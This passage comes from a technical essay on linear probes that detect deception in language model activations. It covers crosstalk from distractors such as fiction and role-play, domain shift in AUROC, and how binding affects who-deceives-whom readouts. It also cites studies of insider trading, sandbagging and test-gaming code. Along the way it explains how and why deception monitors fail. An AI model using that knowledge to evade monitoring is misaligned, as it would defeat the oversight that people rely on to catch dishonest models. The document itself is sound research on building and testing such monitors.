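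Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used more realistic correlations and got a different result. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained autoencoders to compress that record into a shorter vector and reconstruct it. Related words often ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap helped reconstruction. For example, "December" raised the reconstructed value of "Christmas", which is usually correct because the words tend to occur together. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed it badly, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction.

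Sharing directions also allows smaller weights. If each of m features has its own direction of length 1, the squared lengths add up to about m, whereas projecting the data onto its d most important dimensions requires a total of only d. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights commonly used in training language models, therefore favours sharing, and so does a small d.

Overlapping features can still be linearly accessible. No two month directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a fairly loose test of linear accessibility, but only a nonlinear decoder could recover 4,073 rarer words.

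These autoencoders are far simpler than a language model and receive no information about word order, but text about deception has correlations of the same kind. Stories contain many lies, so a model might gain from letting the directions of fiction and deception overlap. Suppose the cosine between them is 0.3, which at d = 4,096 is 19 times the typical overlap of two random directions. A probe with w = v_D would then score 0.3 on a fully fictional text with no lies. It would take about 370 random features to typically produce that much crosstalk. Prieto and colleagues note that overlap stops matching the signal when the correlations in new data differ from those in training. This happens when a deception monitor reads fiction that contains no lies.

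### Features with several dimensions

Some features can't be represented along a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to compute, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another.

A linear probe can read such a feature only partly. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and w points towards Wednesday, then Wednesday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold between the two isolates Wednesday. Within that plane, a probe can pick out any run of neighbouring days, but no straight line separates Monday and Thursday from the other five. Nobody has shown that models arrange kinds of deception in a similar way, but if one did, a single probe could miss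 some kinds however much data it was trained on.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the points between the weekdays on the circle have no clear meaning. When they moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's later activations changed in seven steps, barely moving near each day and shifting quickly in between. The gaps didn't represent time of day either, because 99.8% of its variation lay outside the plane of the circle. The weekdays therefore behave more like seven separate states than one continuous quantity, which makes it easier to separate adjacent days with a threshold.

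Capacity formulas also assume that only a few features are active on any input, but sparse autoencoders often learn directions that are active on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense directions are artefacts of training. They removed the subspace that the directions span and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. Few new dense directions appeared, whereas the new autoencoder should have produced them again if training were the cause. Dense features whose strength varies add crosstalk to nearly every probe score.

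### The best probe for a given training set

Training can turn w away from strong distractors, and there is a formula for how far it should turn. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations on deceptive and honest training examples, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, averaged over the two classes. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·(μ₁ − μ₀), and the variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣw. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

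SNR = w·(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀΣw).

To maximise it, substitute u = Σ^(1/2)w. The ratio becomes the inner product of Σ^(−1/2)(μ₁ − μ₀) with u, divided by the length of u, and this is greatest when the two vectors point the same way. Converting back gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Ronald Fisher introduced this classifier in 1936. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reviews the background result that AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2) for normally distributed scores. With random crosstalk, Σ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so Σ⁻¹ barely changes the direction of w, and the formula approximately reduces to the one for random features.

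A strong distractor changes this. Suppose deception has direction a, role-play has direction b, and role-play varies in training independently of the label with variance s². Let all other crosstalk be evenly spread, with variance η² in every direction. Then Σ = η²I + s²bbᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and inverting it gives

w ∝ a − [s²/(s² + η²)] (a·b) b.

If role-play never varies in training, s is zero and the probe points along a. As s grows, the fraction in square brackets approaches 1, and w approaches the part of a that is perpendicular to b.

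Removing a probe's response to one distractor can increase its response to another. For example, let deception have direction a = (1, 0) and role-play have direction b = (0.6, 0.8), so that they overlap by 0.6. When role-play varies strongly in training, the formula gives a − 0.6b = (0.64, −0.48), or w = (0.8, −0.6) after rescaling to length 1. This probe scores role-play at 0 and deception at 0.8. Now suppose a distractor absent from training has direction c = (0.6, −0.8). It also overlaps with deception by 0.6, but the probe scores it at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, higher than deception.

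| Direction | Score with w = a | Score with w = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, a | 1 | 0.8 |
| Role-play, b (varies in training) | 0.6 | 0 |
| New distractor, c (absent from training) | 0.6 | 0.96 |

The problem also occurs in more than two dimensions, where c need not point away from b. For example, c could overlap with deception by 0.6 and be perpendicular to role-play. Its score would then be 0.75, still 94% of deception's score. Cancelling role-play lowers deception's score without lowering the scores of most other distractors.

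Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same tilt in logistic regression probes for truth. They consider it a drawback for finding the direction in which a model represents truth, but they recommend it for classifying more data of the same kind and apply it with Σ⁻¹. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) explains the tilt as a shearing of the data. An overlapping feature slants the clouds of true and false examples, so the perpendicular to the boundary between them no longer points along the feature of interest. In the example above, these two directions differ by 37 degrees.

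Garg and colleagues prove that overlap between feature directions does not by itself prevent linear probes from reading the features. In one example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so both features can be read perfectly. In a more extreme construction, linear probes can still read the features even though all their directions are nearly parallel. Interference from a distractor therefore depends on how much the probe w overlaps with the distractor's direction, which can differ greatly from how much the deception direction v_D does.

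Perfect cancellation makes a probe more sensitive to noise. In the planar example, w needs a length of 1/0.8 = 1.25 to read deception at full strength while scoring role-play at zero, and all other crosstalk grows by the same factor. For a general overlap ρ, the factor is 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 at an overlap of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' result that if feature and probe vectors must all have lengths near 1, accurate readout requires different features to be nearly perpendicular.

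A penalty on large weights acts much like a larger η², keeping w closer to the plain difference of means. Probes with different penalties can therefore have the same accuracy but different distractors. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained logistic regression probes for truth on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Training accuracy was at least 98% at every penalty, but the unpenalised probe and the most heavily penalised one shared only four of their 30 top-weighted sparse autoencoder directions.

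### Predicting scores in a new domain

In the additive model, a distractor that training did not cancel adds the same amount to every probe score if it is active at a constant strength throughout the new domain. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold is in the wrong place. If the distractor's strength differs between honest and deceptive replies, it changes the gap between the two classes, and AUROC changes with it.

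Suppose the planar probe's threshold is 0.4, halfway between the average scores for honest and deceptive training examples, and other crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Where the new distractor c is active | False positives | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Every reply, at half strength | 66% | nearly 100% | 0.998 |
| A random half of replies, at full strength | 51% | 98.9% | 0.82 |
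| Honest replies only, at full strength | 99.7% | 97.7% | 0.29 |
| Deceptive replies only, at full strength | 2.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 1 |

In the second row, the probe is useless at its old threshold, but a new threshold set on honest text from the same domain would fully restore its performance. A distractor that lowers every score by the same amount instead produces almost no false positives but reduces recall to 34%. In the third row, the distractor is unrelated to the label but still reduces AUROC, because it spreads out the scores within each class. The last row is the most misleading for an evaluator because the test result looks excellent, but much of the score comes from c, and that part would disappear on deceptive replies without c.

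Some published evidence fits the first prediction. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of short excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the context moved all seven activations together without changing their arrangement or rotating them around the circle. If deception behaves like weekdays in this respect, a new context would shift honest and deceptive scores alike. Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC as their main measure partly because they think no threshold is comparable between data that resembles the training set and data that doesn't.

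Researchers also observe falls in AUROC, which a constant shift can't explain. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets involving a model that has engaged in insider trading, and 0.606 on one involving sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

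Yoo and Skapars kept only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most, called principal components. Probes trained on the new datasets within this space reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so these directions contained information that could be used to detect deception there. Yoo and Skapars then searched for a smaller set of components, using labels from the new datasets to choose the components but only role-play data to fit the weights. With about 15 components, AUROC on the harder insider trading set rose from 0.706 to 0.929, and with about 14, AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. Because the search used those labels, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a developer could expect. They do show that the role-play data contained a signal that transfers, and that the full probe mixed it with others that don't.

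AUROC may also be low because the model represents deception in the new domain along a different direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have some truth directions that work across many domains and others specific to one. It also finds that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, moves sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) further from other kinds of falsehood. Researchers can help distinguish the explanations by measuring the two parts of the SNR separately: the gap between the classes' average scores and the spread within each class. A small gap suggests that w misses the new form of deception, or that a distractor on honest replies offsets it. A normal gap with a wide spread suggests distractors that vary independently of the label.

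The ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work in the other's domain. It counts all d dimensions equally, although activations vary much more in some than in others. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by the covariance of the new data:

wᵀΣ′w′ / √((wᵀΣ′w)(w′ᵀΣ′w′)).

Here w is the old probe, w′ is a probe trained on the new domain, and Σ′ is the covariance of all the new activations, with both classes pooled. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Across three language models and 24 datasets about truth, gender and general language tasks, a linear fit on this correlation explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every setting tested. A linear fit on the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. When the best probe separates the classes well, the paper's formula gives an AUROC of 0.75 for a correlation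 of 0.43. Training w′ requires labelled examples from the new domain, so the method is more useful for explaining a probe's failure than for predicting it.

### Listing what a probe responds to

Researchers can look for a probe's distractors before deployment by starting with honest texts that resemble deception in one respect. The examples below separate concepts that deception datasets often mix.

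| Honest test text | Example | Possible distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | A short story in which a character lies to the police | Lies told by someone else |
| Role-play | The assistant speaks as a pirate and gives correct directions | Adopting a persona |
| Discussion of lying | An explanation of how confidence tricks work | Deception as a topic |
| Sincere error | A wrong date that the model gives consistently | Falsity |
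| Refusal | The assistant declines an instruction to mislead a customer | Being told to deceive |

The shift for each kind of text is its average probe score minus the average for plain honest text. With 100 texts of a kind, the average is accurate to about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is enough to detect a shift that would make the threshold unreliable. But 100 texts are too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%, since only one false alarm would be expected. Adding deceptive versions of the same texts shows whether the distractor also affects how well the probe ranks deceptive texts above honest ones. A researcher should calculate AUROC within each kind of text and with all kinds pooled. If it is high within each kind but low in the pool, the distractors shift the scores of whole groups of texts relative to one another.

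The texts show that the score moves but not which internal feature moves it. A sparse autoencoder can help with this. Let dᵢ be its learned directions, fᵢ their strengths on an activation and e the reconstruction error. Between two sets of texts,

difference in average score = Σ (difference in average fᵢ)(w·dᵢ) + w·(difference in average e).

Each term in the sum is one learned direction's contribution to the gap between, say, fiction and plain text. To get an idea of what the largest contributors represent, one can read the texts on which they are most active.

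A quicker method is to rank the directions by w·dᵢ alone. If w and all the dᵢ have length 1 and d = 4,096, the largest overlap among 100,000 random directions would be about 0.07, so an overlap well above that is unlikely to be due to chance. But this ranking includes directions that are rarely or never active on the texts in question. Tiwari and colleagues compared it with a method that also considers activity, using a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The two methods shared only three of their top 16 directions. Removing the 16 chosen by overlap alone changed the probe's score by 16% on average, compared with 40% for the 16 chosen by the other method.

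They also tested whether the same directions affected the model's answers. Removing directions that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output reversed 12% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% when they removed the 16 directions most aligned with the probe. A direction with little influence on the answer still matters for a monitor because it can cause a false alarm.

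The list can be seriously incomplete. Tiwari and colleagues applied the same analysis to a probe on Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for only 26% of the probe's score margin, and the other 74% was in the error e. Removing the directions that the probe weighted most reversed about a third of its classifications on reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones. Analysts should therefore calculate the last term in the equation above first. If it dominates, the dictionary lacks most of what the probe uses, and naming the directions it does contain explains little.

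Even when the error is small, one learned direction can mix correlated features, and a feature with several dimensions can be split among many directions. For a circle or another feature that occupies a known subspace, the length of w's projection onto that subspace is a better measure than any single overlap, because it equals the largest score that a unit-length activation in the subspace can produce. Frequently active directions should stay on the list, since Sun and colleagues' results suggest that they are real features of the activations.

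Principal components can also be used to check for overlap, without a sparse autoencoder. Yoo and Skapars took the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples for each of their 100 components and asked a language model to describe the contrast. A language model then rated how likely each contrast was to carry over to other kinds of deception, without seeing any of the new datasets. Restricting the probe to the 19 top-rated components raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The descriptions were good enough to remove some distractors, but they came only from role-play examples, and no component captures a distractor that hardly varies in those examples.

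## Deciding whether deception is one feature or a bound relation

"The assistant is deceiving the user" describes a relation. It attributes an act to a particular agent and links what the assistant says to what it believes, since a lie requires the two to differ. The predictions so far have treated deception as a single feature with its own direction. If a language model instead represents deception by binding several features together, a linear probe's errors depend on how the model binds them.

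### The two-agent example

Suppose an assistant truthfully tells the user how Alice lied to the police. In a second text, Alice was honest and the assistant lies about her. If the model simply adds up the features that are present, both texts give the same activation:

ASSISTANT + HONEST + ALICE + DECEPTIVE

No decoder can tell the two texts apart, however complex it is or however much training data it has. A probe that flags the second text also flags the first, and its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5.

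*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin et al., 2026) gives a similar pair of cases: a model that plans to deceive its user, and a user who plans to deceive the model. Both cases involve the same concepts, but a monitor for deceptive models should respond only to the first.

Language models can usually answer questions about who did what, so they must store more than a bare sum. But the extra information may be in a form that a linear probe can't use, or spread over several tokens.

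### What a probe reads under each form of binding

The following predictions come from algebra, not from measurements on language models. They assume random vectors of +1s and −1s, with scores scaled so that a perfect match gives 1.

Smolensky's tensor product multiplies every entry of ASSISTANT by every entry of DECEPTIVE, so an activation of 4,096 numbers can hold the product of two 64-entry vectors. The inner product of two such tensor products is the inner product of the agents times that of the properties. A probe with the weights ASSISTANT ⊗ DECEPTIVE therefore scores 1 when the assistant is deceptive. When Alice is deceptive, it typically scores only about ±0.125, because random 64-entry vectors overlap by about 1/8. The probe can distinguish the assistant's deception from Alice's, but each pair that shares one member with its target causes eight times as much crosstalk as a random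 4,096-entry vector would.

The elementwise product keeps the full length for both vectors. Write aⱼ for the entries of ASSISTANT and cⱼ for those of DECEPTIVE. The inner product of ASSISTANT ∗ DECEPTIVE with DECEPTIVE is

Σ aⱼcⱼcⱼ = Σ aⱼ,

because cⱼ² is always 1. This is a sum of d random signs, so the cosine is typically 1/√d, the same as for two unrelated vectors. That is 0.03 at d = 1,000 and 0.016 at d = 4,096. With 100 other active features, the crosstalk is ten times larger than this, so a probe along DECEPTIVE misses the deception entirely.

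However, a probe along ASSISTANT ∗ DECEPTIVE works. Unbinding an activation with ASSISTANT and comparing the result with DECEPTIVE gives the same number as taking the activation's inner product with ASSISTANT ∗ DECEPTIVE. A linear probe therefore needs no separate unbinding step when the agent is known in advance.

Elementwise multiplication gives the same result in any order, as Schlegel and colleagues point out, so ASSISTANT ∗ DECEIVES ∗ USER equals USER ∗ DECEIVES ∗ ASSISTANT. To record who deceives whom, a designer would bind each party to a role vector, as in AGENT ∗ ASSISTANT + PATIENT ∗ USER.

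Binding by matrix multiplication depends on order. In the version that Schlegel and colleagues include in their comparison, the matrix preserves lengths, and multiplying by its transpose undoes the binding. If each agent has its own random matrix, the bound vector again has a typical cosine of 1/√d with DECEPTIVE. But training may not produce random matrices. If the assistant's matrix turns DECEPTIVE into a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.3, a probe along DECEPTIVE receives a signal of strength 0.3. With 100 active features, the probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate would be only about 34%.

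A model can also bind by adding the same tag to both members of a pair. The activation at the token "Alice" is then ALICE + t₁ and the one at "deceptive" is DECEPTIVE + t₁, while the assistant and "honest" both get t₂. The model finds Alice's property at the token with the matching tag. A probe along DECEPTIVE scores 1 at the token "deceptive" whichever tag is there, so it detects deception but does not identify who deceives.

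Giving the probe some weight along t₂ helps only if the assistant always has that tag. Suppose tags follow the order of mention and every training text mentions the assistant second. The probe could then learn to detect that the second agent is deceptive, and it would fail when the order changed. Averaging activations over tokens erases the pairing, because the total contains each tag twice whichever agent is deceptive.

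| Form of binding, at d = 4,096 | Probe along DECEPTIVE, assistant deceives | Probe along the assistant's bound pair, assistant deceives | Same probe, Alice deceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Not defined, as the lengths differ | 1 | about ±0.125 |
| Elementwise product | about ±0.016 | 1 | about ±0.016 |
| Random matrix | about ±0.016 | 1 | about ±0.016 |
| Added tags, read at "deceptive" | 1 | 1 if the assistant's tag is fixed | Lower, but only if the tags differ reliably |

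### New roles

Binding can help a monitor that watches only one assistant. As long as the vectors for ASSISTANT and DECEPTIVE don't change, ASSISTANT ∗ DECEPTIVE is a fixed vector, and a linear probe can detect it like any other feature. Such a probe would not respond to Alice's lies, which would prevent many false alarms on fiction and news reports.

A probe trained in one role may fail when the assistant takes on another. Suppose researchers train a probe on honest and deceptive replies in the assistant's usual role, so that w points along ASSISTANT ∗ (DECEPTIVE − HONEST). With 100 other active features, the probe separates those replies almost perfectly. When the assistant speaks as a pirate, the model instead stores PIRATE ∗ DECEPTIVE or PIRATE ∗ HONEST. If PIRATE and ASSISTANT are independent random vectors, the gap between the classes shrinks to about 2% of its former size. AUROC would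 typically be about 0.56 or 0.44, depending on the sign of a chance overlap. That overlap is fixed within a given model, so a larger test set would not average it away.

Training on more roles would not solve this. A probe trained on sixteen random roles has to divide its weights among sixteen nearly perpendicular directions. Its AUROC falls to about 0.95 on those roles and is still close to chance on a seventeenth.

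A model's role vectors are probably not independent, since pirates and assistants are both speakers in a conversation. Schlegel and colleagues list Plate's requirement that binding similar vectors should give similar results. If ASSISTANT and PIRATE have a cosine of 0.5, half the gap between honest and deceptive replies remains when the role changes, and the probe's AUROC stays above 0.99. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore evidence of binding only if the new role is very different from the old one, and successful transfer doesn't rule out binding.

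### How bound pairs use capacity

A bound pair takes up about as much room as a single item. Schlegel and colleagues drew 1,000 random vectors and measured how many dimensions it took to store and retrieve either fifteen single vectors or fifteen bound pairs. With elementwise products of +1s and −1s and ordinary addition, it took 470 dimensions for single vectors and 490 for pairs. Matrix binding needed 510 and 570. The gap was largest for a scheme with mostly zero entries, which binds by shifting one vector along by an amount that depends on the other. It needed 320 dimensions for single vectors and 570 for pairs.

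In the crosstalk model, each stored pair therefore adds one to k, the number of active features. The number of possible pairs matters much less. A thousand agents and a thousand properties can form a million pairs. With 100 active at once, Vompa's bound gives a sufficient dimension of about 15,300 for reading any of these pairs, compared with about 9,800 for reading any of a thousand single features.

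Storing every pair of active features would take much more capacity. Twenty active features form 190 pairs. If the model stored all of them at full strength alongside the features themselves, recall for a single feature at a 1% false positive rate would be about 98%. With 100 active features there are 4,950 pairs, and recall drops to about 8%. A model must therefore store only some pairs in one activation, or store most of them weakly. Whether it stores "the assistant is deceptive" presumably depends on how often doing so helps it predict text.

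### Statements, beliefs and exclusive-or

Lying depends on the relation between what the assistant says and what it believes. Let x be 1 if the assistant asserts a claim and 0 if it denies it, and let y be 1 if it believes the claim and 0 if it believes the opposite. The assistant is lying when exactly one of x and y is 1, so lying is the exclusive-or of x and y.

| Reply | x | y | xy | x + y − 2xy |
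|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts that Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denies that Paris is in France | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asserts that Paris is in Italy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denies that Paris is in Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe that reads only x and y gives a score of αx + βy + c. The scores of the two lies add up to α + β + 2c, and so do those of the two honest replies. The probe therefore can't put both lies above a threshold and both honest replies below it. If the four cases are equally common, AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of weights, although a suitable threshold can still classify three of the four cases correctly.

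The missing feature is the product xy, shown in the last column of the table. If the activation also contains xy as a feature with its own direction, the probe can compute x + y − 2xy, which is 1 for lies and 0 for honest replies. The model has to compute the product because a linear probe cannot.

Binding poses the same problem. As Schlegel and colleagues note, exclusive-or on bits is equivalent to multiplication on +1s and −1s. An elementwise product is therefore d exclusive-ors, one per dimension, which is why its parts can't be read directly from it. Matching tags is also an exclusive-or problem when there are two tags, and the assistant is deceptive if ASSISTANT and DECEPTIVE carry the same one. Even a linear probe that read both tokens at once could not detect the match without a product of the two tags.

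Ordinary network layers can compute the necessary products. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on 100 binary inputs, three of them active at a time. The network had to output whether both inputs were active for each of the 4,950 pairs. Each of its 1,000 neurons added up weighted inputs and replaced negative totals with zero. After training, nearly every weight had one of two values, roughly 0.1 or −0.25 in a representative case.

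For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to whether each input has a positive or a negative weight. If we ignore the other inputs, a linear readout can compute the product by adding the outputs of the two groups whose weights have matching signs and subtracting those of the two mixed groups. With different readout weights, the same four groups give the exclusive-or. This becomes harder when many inputs are active. With about ten or more active, training began to favour cruder solutions, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. One such solution was 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which has no product term.

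Even if the product is available, a probe may not learn to use it. Newgas discusses Sam Marks's 2024 argument that if every training example has y = 0, x and the exclusive-or are equal throughout the training data, so the probe could learn either. They give opposite answers when y = 1. Newgas replies that the exclusive-or needs larger weights in the toy network, so a penalty on large weights makes the probe more likely to learn x. Counting one weight for each group of neurons, the weight vector for the exclusive-or is about 2.4 times as long as the one for x.

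This reply is reassuring about probes for x, which were Marks's concern, but discouraging about lie detection, where the exclusive-or is the target. If all the claims in a training set are false, the probe will tend to learn "asserts the claim" instead of "lies". On true claims, it would then flag honest assertions and miss dishonest denials. The Pluto recipe doesn't cause this problem or test for it, because the words it probes contain nothing false.

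### Binding in trained language models

Of the specific forms of binding, added tags have the best evidence. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-30B short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. They call the tags binding IDs, and they estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging activations over many texts. They then swapped the tags on the two countries without changing the countries themselves.

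Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model assigned Bob's city to Alice and Alice's city to Bob. Swapping the tags on the people had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, since swapping vectors that only correlated with the pairing would not reverse the answers.

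The tags also work fairly well across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, tags from a coloured-shapes task gave 71% accuracy and tags from a fruit task gave 80%. The task's own tags gave 88%, and guessing would give about 33%. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound a property directly to its entity. If deception is bound by tags, as the countries are, a linear probe would respond to it regardless of who deceives.

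Later work connects the tags with order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts that list seven boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction sorted the boxes by order of mention. Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer from coffee to stone, then to map, and so on down the list. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on order, independent of content, as a common finding in language models. A deception probe trained on texts with a fixed order of agents could also rely on order, as in the example above where the assistant always came second.

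Order becomes an unreliable way to retrieve bound words in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from three families on lists of up to twenty word groups such as "Ann loves pie". They replaced the activation at the last token with one from a different text, chosen so that each possible mechanism would lead to a different answer. In the middle of a list of twenty, order accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b's behaviour. The models also retrieved an answer through the word bound to it, or through a direct pointer to the answer. A simple model that combined all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the language models' output probabilities.

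Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe earlier findings that models gather information about a whole group at the group's last token. This could make a linear probe more useful than it would be with pure tags. If the activation at "deceptive" also contains ALICE, a probe with weight on both ALICE and DECEPTIVE can identify her deception with a threshold that only the combination exceeds. The probe would have to read the right token, though, because the two-agent problem returns at a token that has gathered information about several agents.

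Entities can also have several relations at once. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which, for example, each person comes from one city and lives in another. They numbered the people and the relations in the order they appear in the text, then fitted a linear map from each city's activation to the numbers of its person and relation. Two to five dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit in Llama3-8B-Instruct. In two dimensions, the activations formed a rough grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

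Moving an activation from one cell towards another changed which answer the model favoured, and disturbing the grid reduced accuracy much more than disturbing random dimensions. The results were similar in Qwen3-8B. Linear probes can therefore read some information about binding, but positions in this grid depend on the order of the text. If "deceives" is the first relation in one text and the third in another, a probe for the first row of the grid would not be a probe for deception.

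Dawlah and colleagues come closest to testing who deceives whom, although their sentences describe other actions, such as a doctor treating a nurse. They varied the word order and construction for three word pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) so that position did not reveal who was acting on whom. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe on the end-of-sentence activation recovered the role with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy for familiar word pairs.

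When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence was 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this reversal to the set-up of the test. At the token for the person in question, accuracy was between 59% and 64%. Elementwise or matrix binding predicts this pattern of nearly perfect results on familiar pairs and poor transfer to new ones.

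Another explanation is that activations have thousands of dimensions, and two word pairs are too few to find a direction that all agents share. In one model, a probe restricted to a small random subspace transferred at 71%, better than any probe that used the whole activation, which gives this explanation some support. In another model, however, such a probe reached only 58%. A test with hundreds of word pairs would help distinguish the two explanations.

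Dawlah and colleagues focused mainly on a different kind of monitor, which translates part of an activation into words the model is likely to output. Linear probes on that part recovered the role with 57% to 59% accuracy, slightly below probes on random subspaces of the same size, and nonlinear probes did no better. A list of words such as "model", "user" and "deceive" could therefore be accurate without showing who deceives whom.

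Whether a network learns to bind depends on its training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for which the correct continuation is "tall". Swapping the learned tags changed the answer to the other person's property 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens, and almost always with larger vocabularies. It also did so every time in a network without attention, so the tags don't depend on the design of language models.

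The rate fell from 100% to 44% when each token appeared in training only as a person or only as a property. In a related abstract-pattern task, networks trained on similarly restricted data scored almost perfectly on familiar examples but showed almost no sign of the symbolic mechanism. With a small vocabulary, they failed when the tokens changed roles.

Li and Webb's results suggest a possible weakness in deception probes, although they did not study deception. If assistants in a model's training data are almost always honest and villains almost always deceptive, the model could often predict who is lying from the kind of character, without binding the lie to a speaker. A probe on such a model might respond to villainous characters and miss a lie told by a polite assistant. Large models train on far more varied text than Li and Webb's small networks, so this may not happen in practice.

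### Binding in vision transformers

Image models provide the clearest measurement of how much information about binding a linear readout misses. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and has one spatial token for each patch, plus a summary token for the whole image. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, gave images to the vision transformer DINOv2-Large. Each image contained eighteen coloured objects, using six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes. They trained probes to determine which of the 64 possible colour-shape combinations were present, and calculated how much of the uncertainty each probe removed.

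| Probe | Tokens | Uncertainty removed | Removed beyond what the colours and shapes present explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic, which can multiply entries of the activation | Summary | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep neural network | Summary | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention with a quadratic readout | All spatial tokens | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear probe was reasonably good at detecting which colours and shapes were present, but it learned almost nothing about which colour went with which shape. The quadratic probe did nearly as well as the deep network, so most of the information that these probes could find in the summary token was in products of two of its entries. Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe that had to use the same weights for "red" in every red object and the same weights for "square" in every square one. It lost only 2.4 of the 39.9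 bits of total uncertainty, which suggests that the summary token stores an object roughly as its colour multiplied by its shape.

These percentages don't apply to deception in language models. Images with eighteen objects contain far more pairs than a conversation between two people, and the share of binding information that the probes recovered fell as the number of colours and shapes grew. For sentences about two people, Dawlah and colleagues' linear probes recovered roles almost perfectly from a single token. A language model's last token also differs from a summary token because it has to help predict the next word, and the model can get any information missing from it from earlier tokens.

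Colour and shape are also simpler than deception. Both are visible in the image, and their order doesn't matter. In deception, swapping the deceiver and the deceived changes the meaning, and the text may never state what the deceiver believes. The experiments on language models don't test binding with unstated facts either, because their texts state every fact the model has to bind. Huang and colleagues add that their probes measure what a decoder can recover, which may differ from what the model uses.

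A direct test on deception would use texts that mention both the assistant and Alice, each either honest or deceptive. Researchers would train the probe on the first two cases in the table below and test it on all four. The predicted scores are scaled so that the first case is 0 and the second is 1.

| Assistant | Alice | Deception stored without its agent | Deception bound to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
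| Honest | Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive | Honest | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | Deceptive | 1 | about 0 |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | 2 | about 1 |

The right-hand column would look the same if the model had a single feature for "the speaker is deceiving someone". To distinguish this from a bound pair, researchers could repeat the test with the assistant in several very different roles. A single feature would give similar scores in all of them, while a bound pair would give lower scores as the roles became less like the one in the training data.

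## Choosing training examples that separate deception from its correlates

Even if a model represents deception along a single direction, a probe can learn the wrong feature when that feature matches the label in every training example. More examples of the same kind don't help. The clearest sign that a probe has learned the wrong feature is an AUROC below 0.5 on new data, which ordinary crosstalk can't cause.

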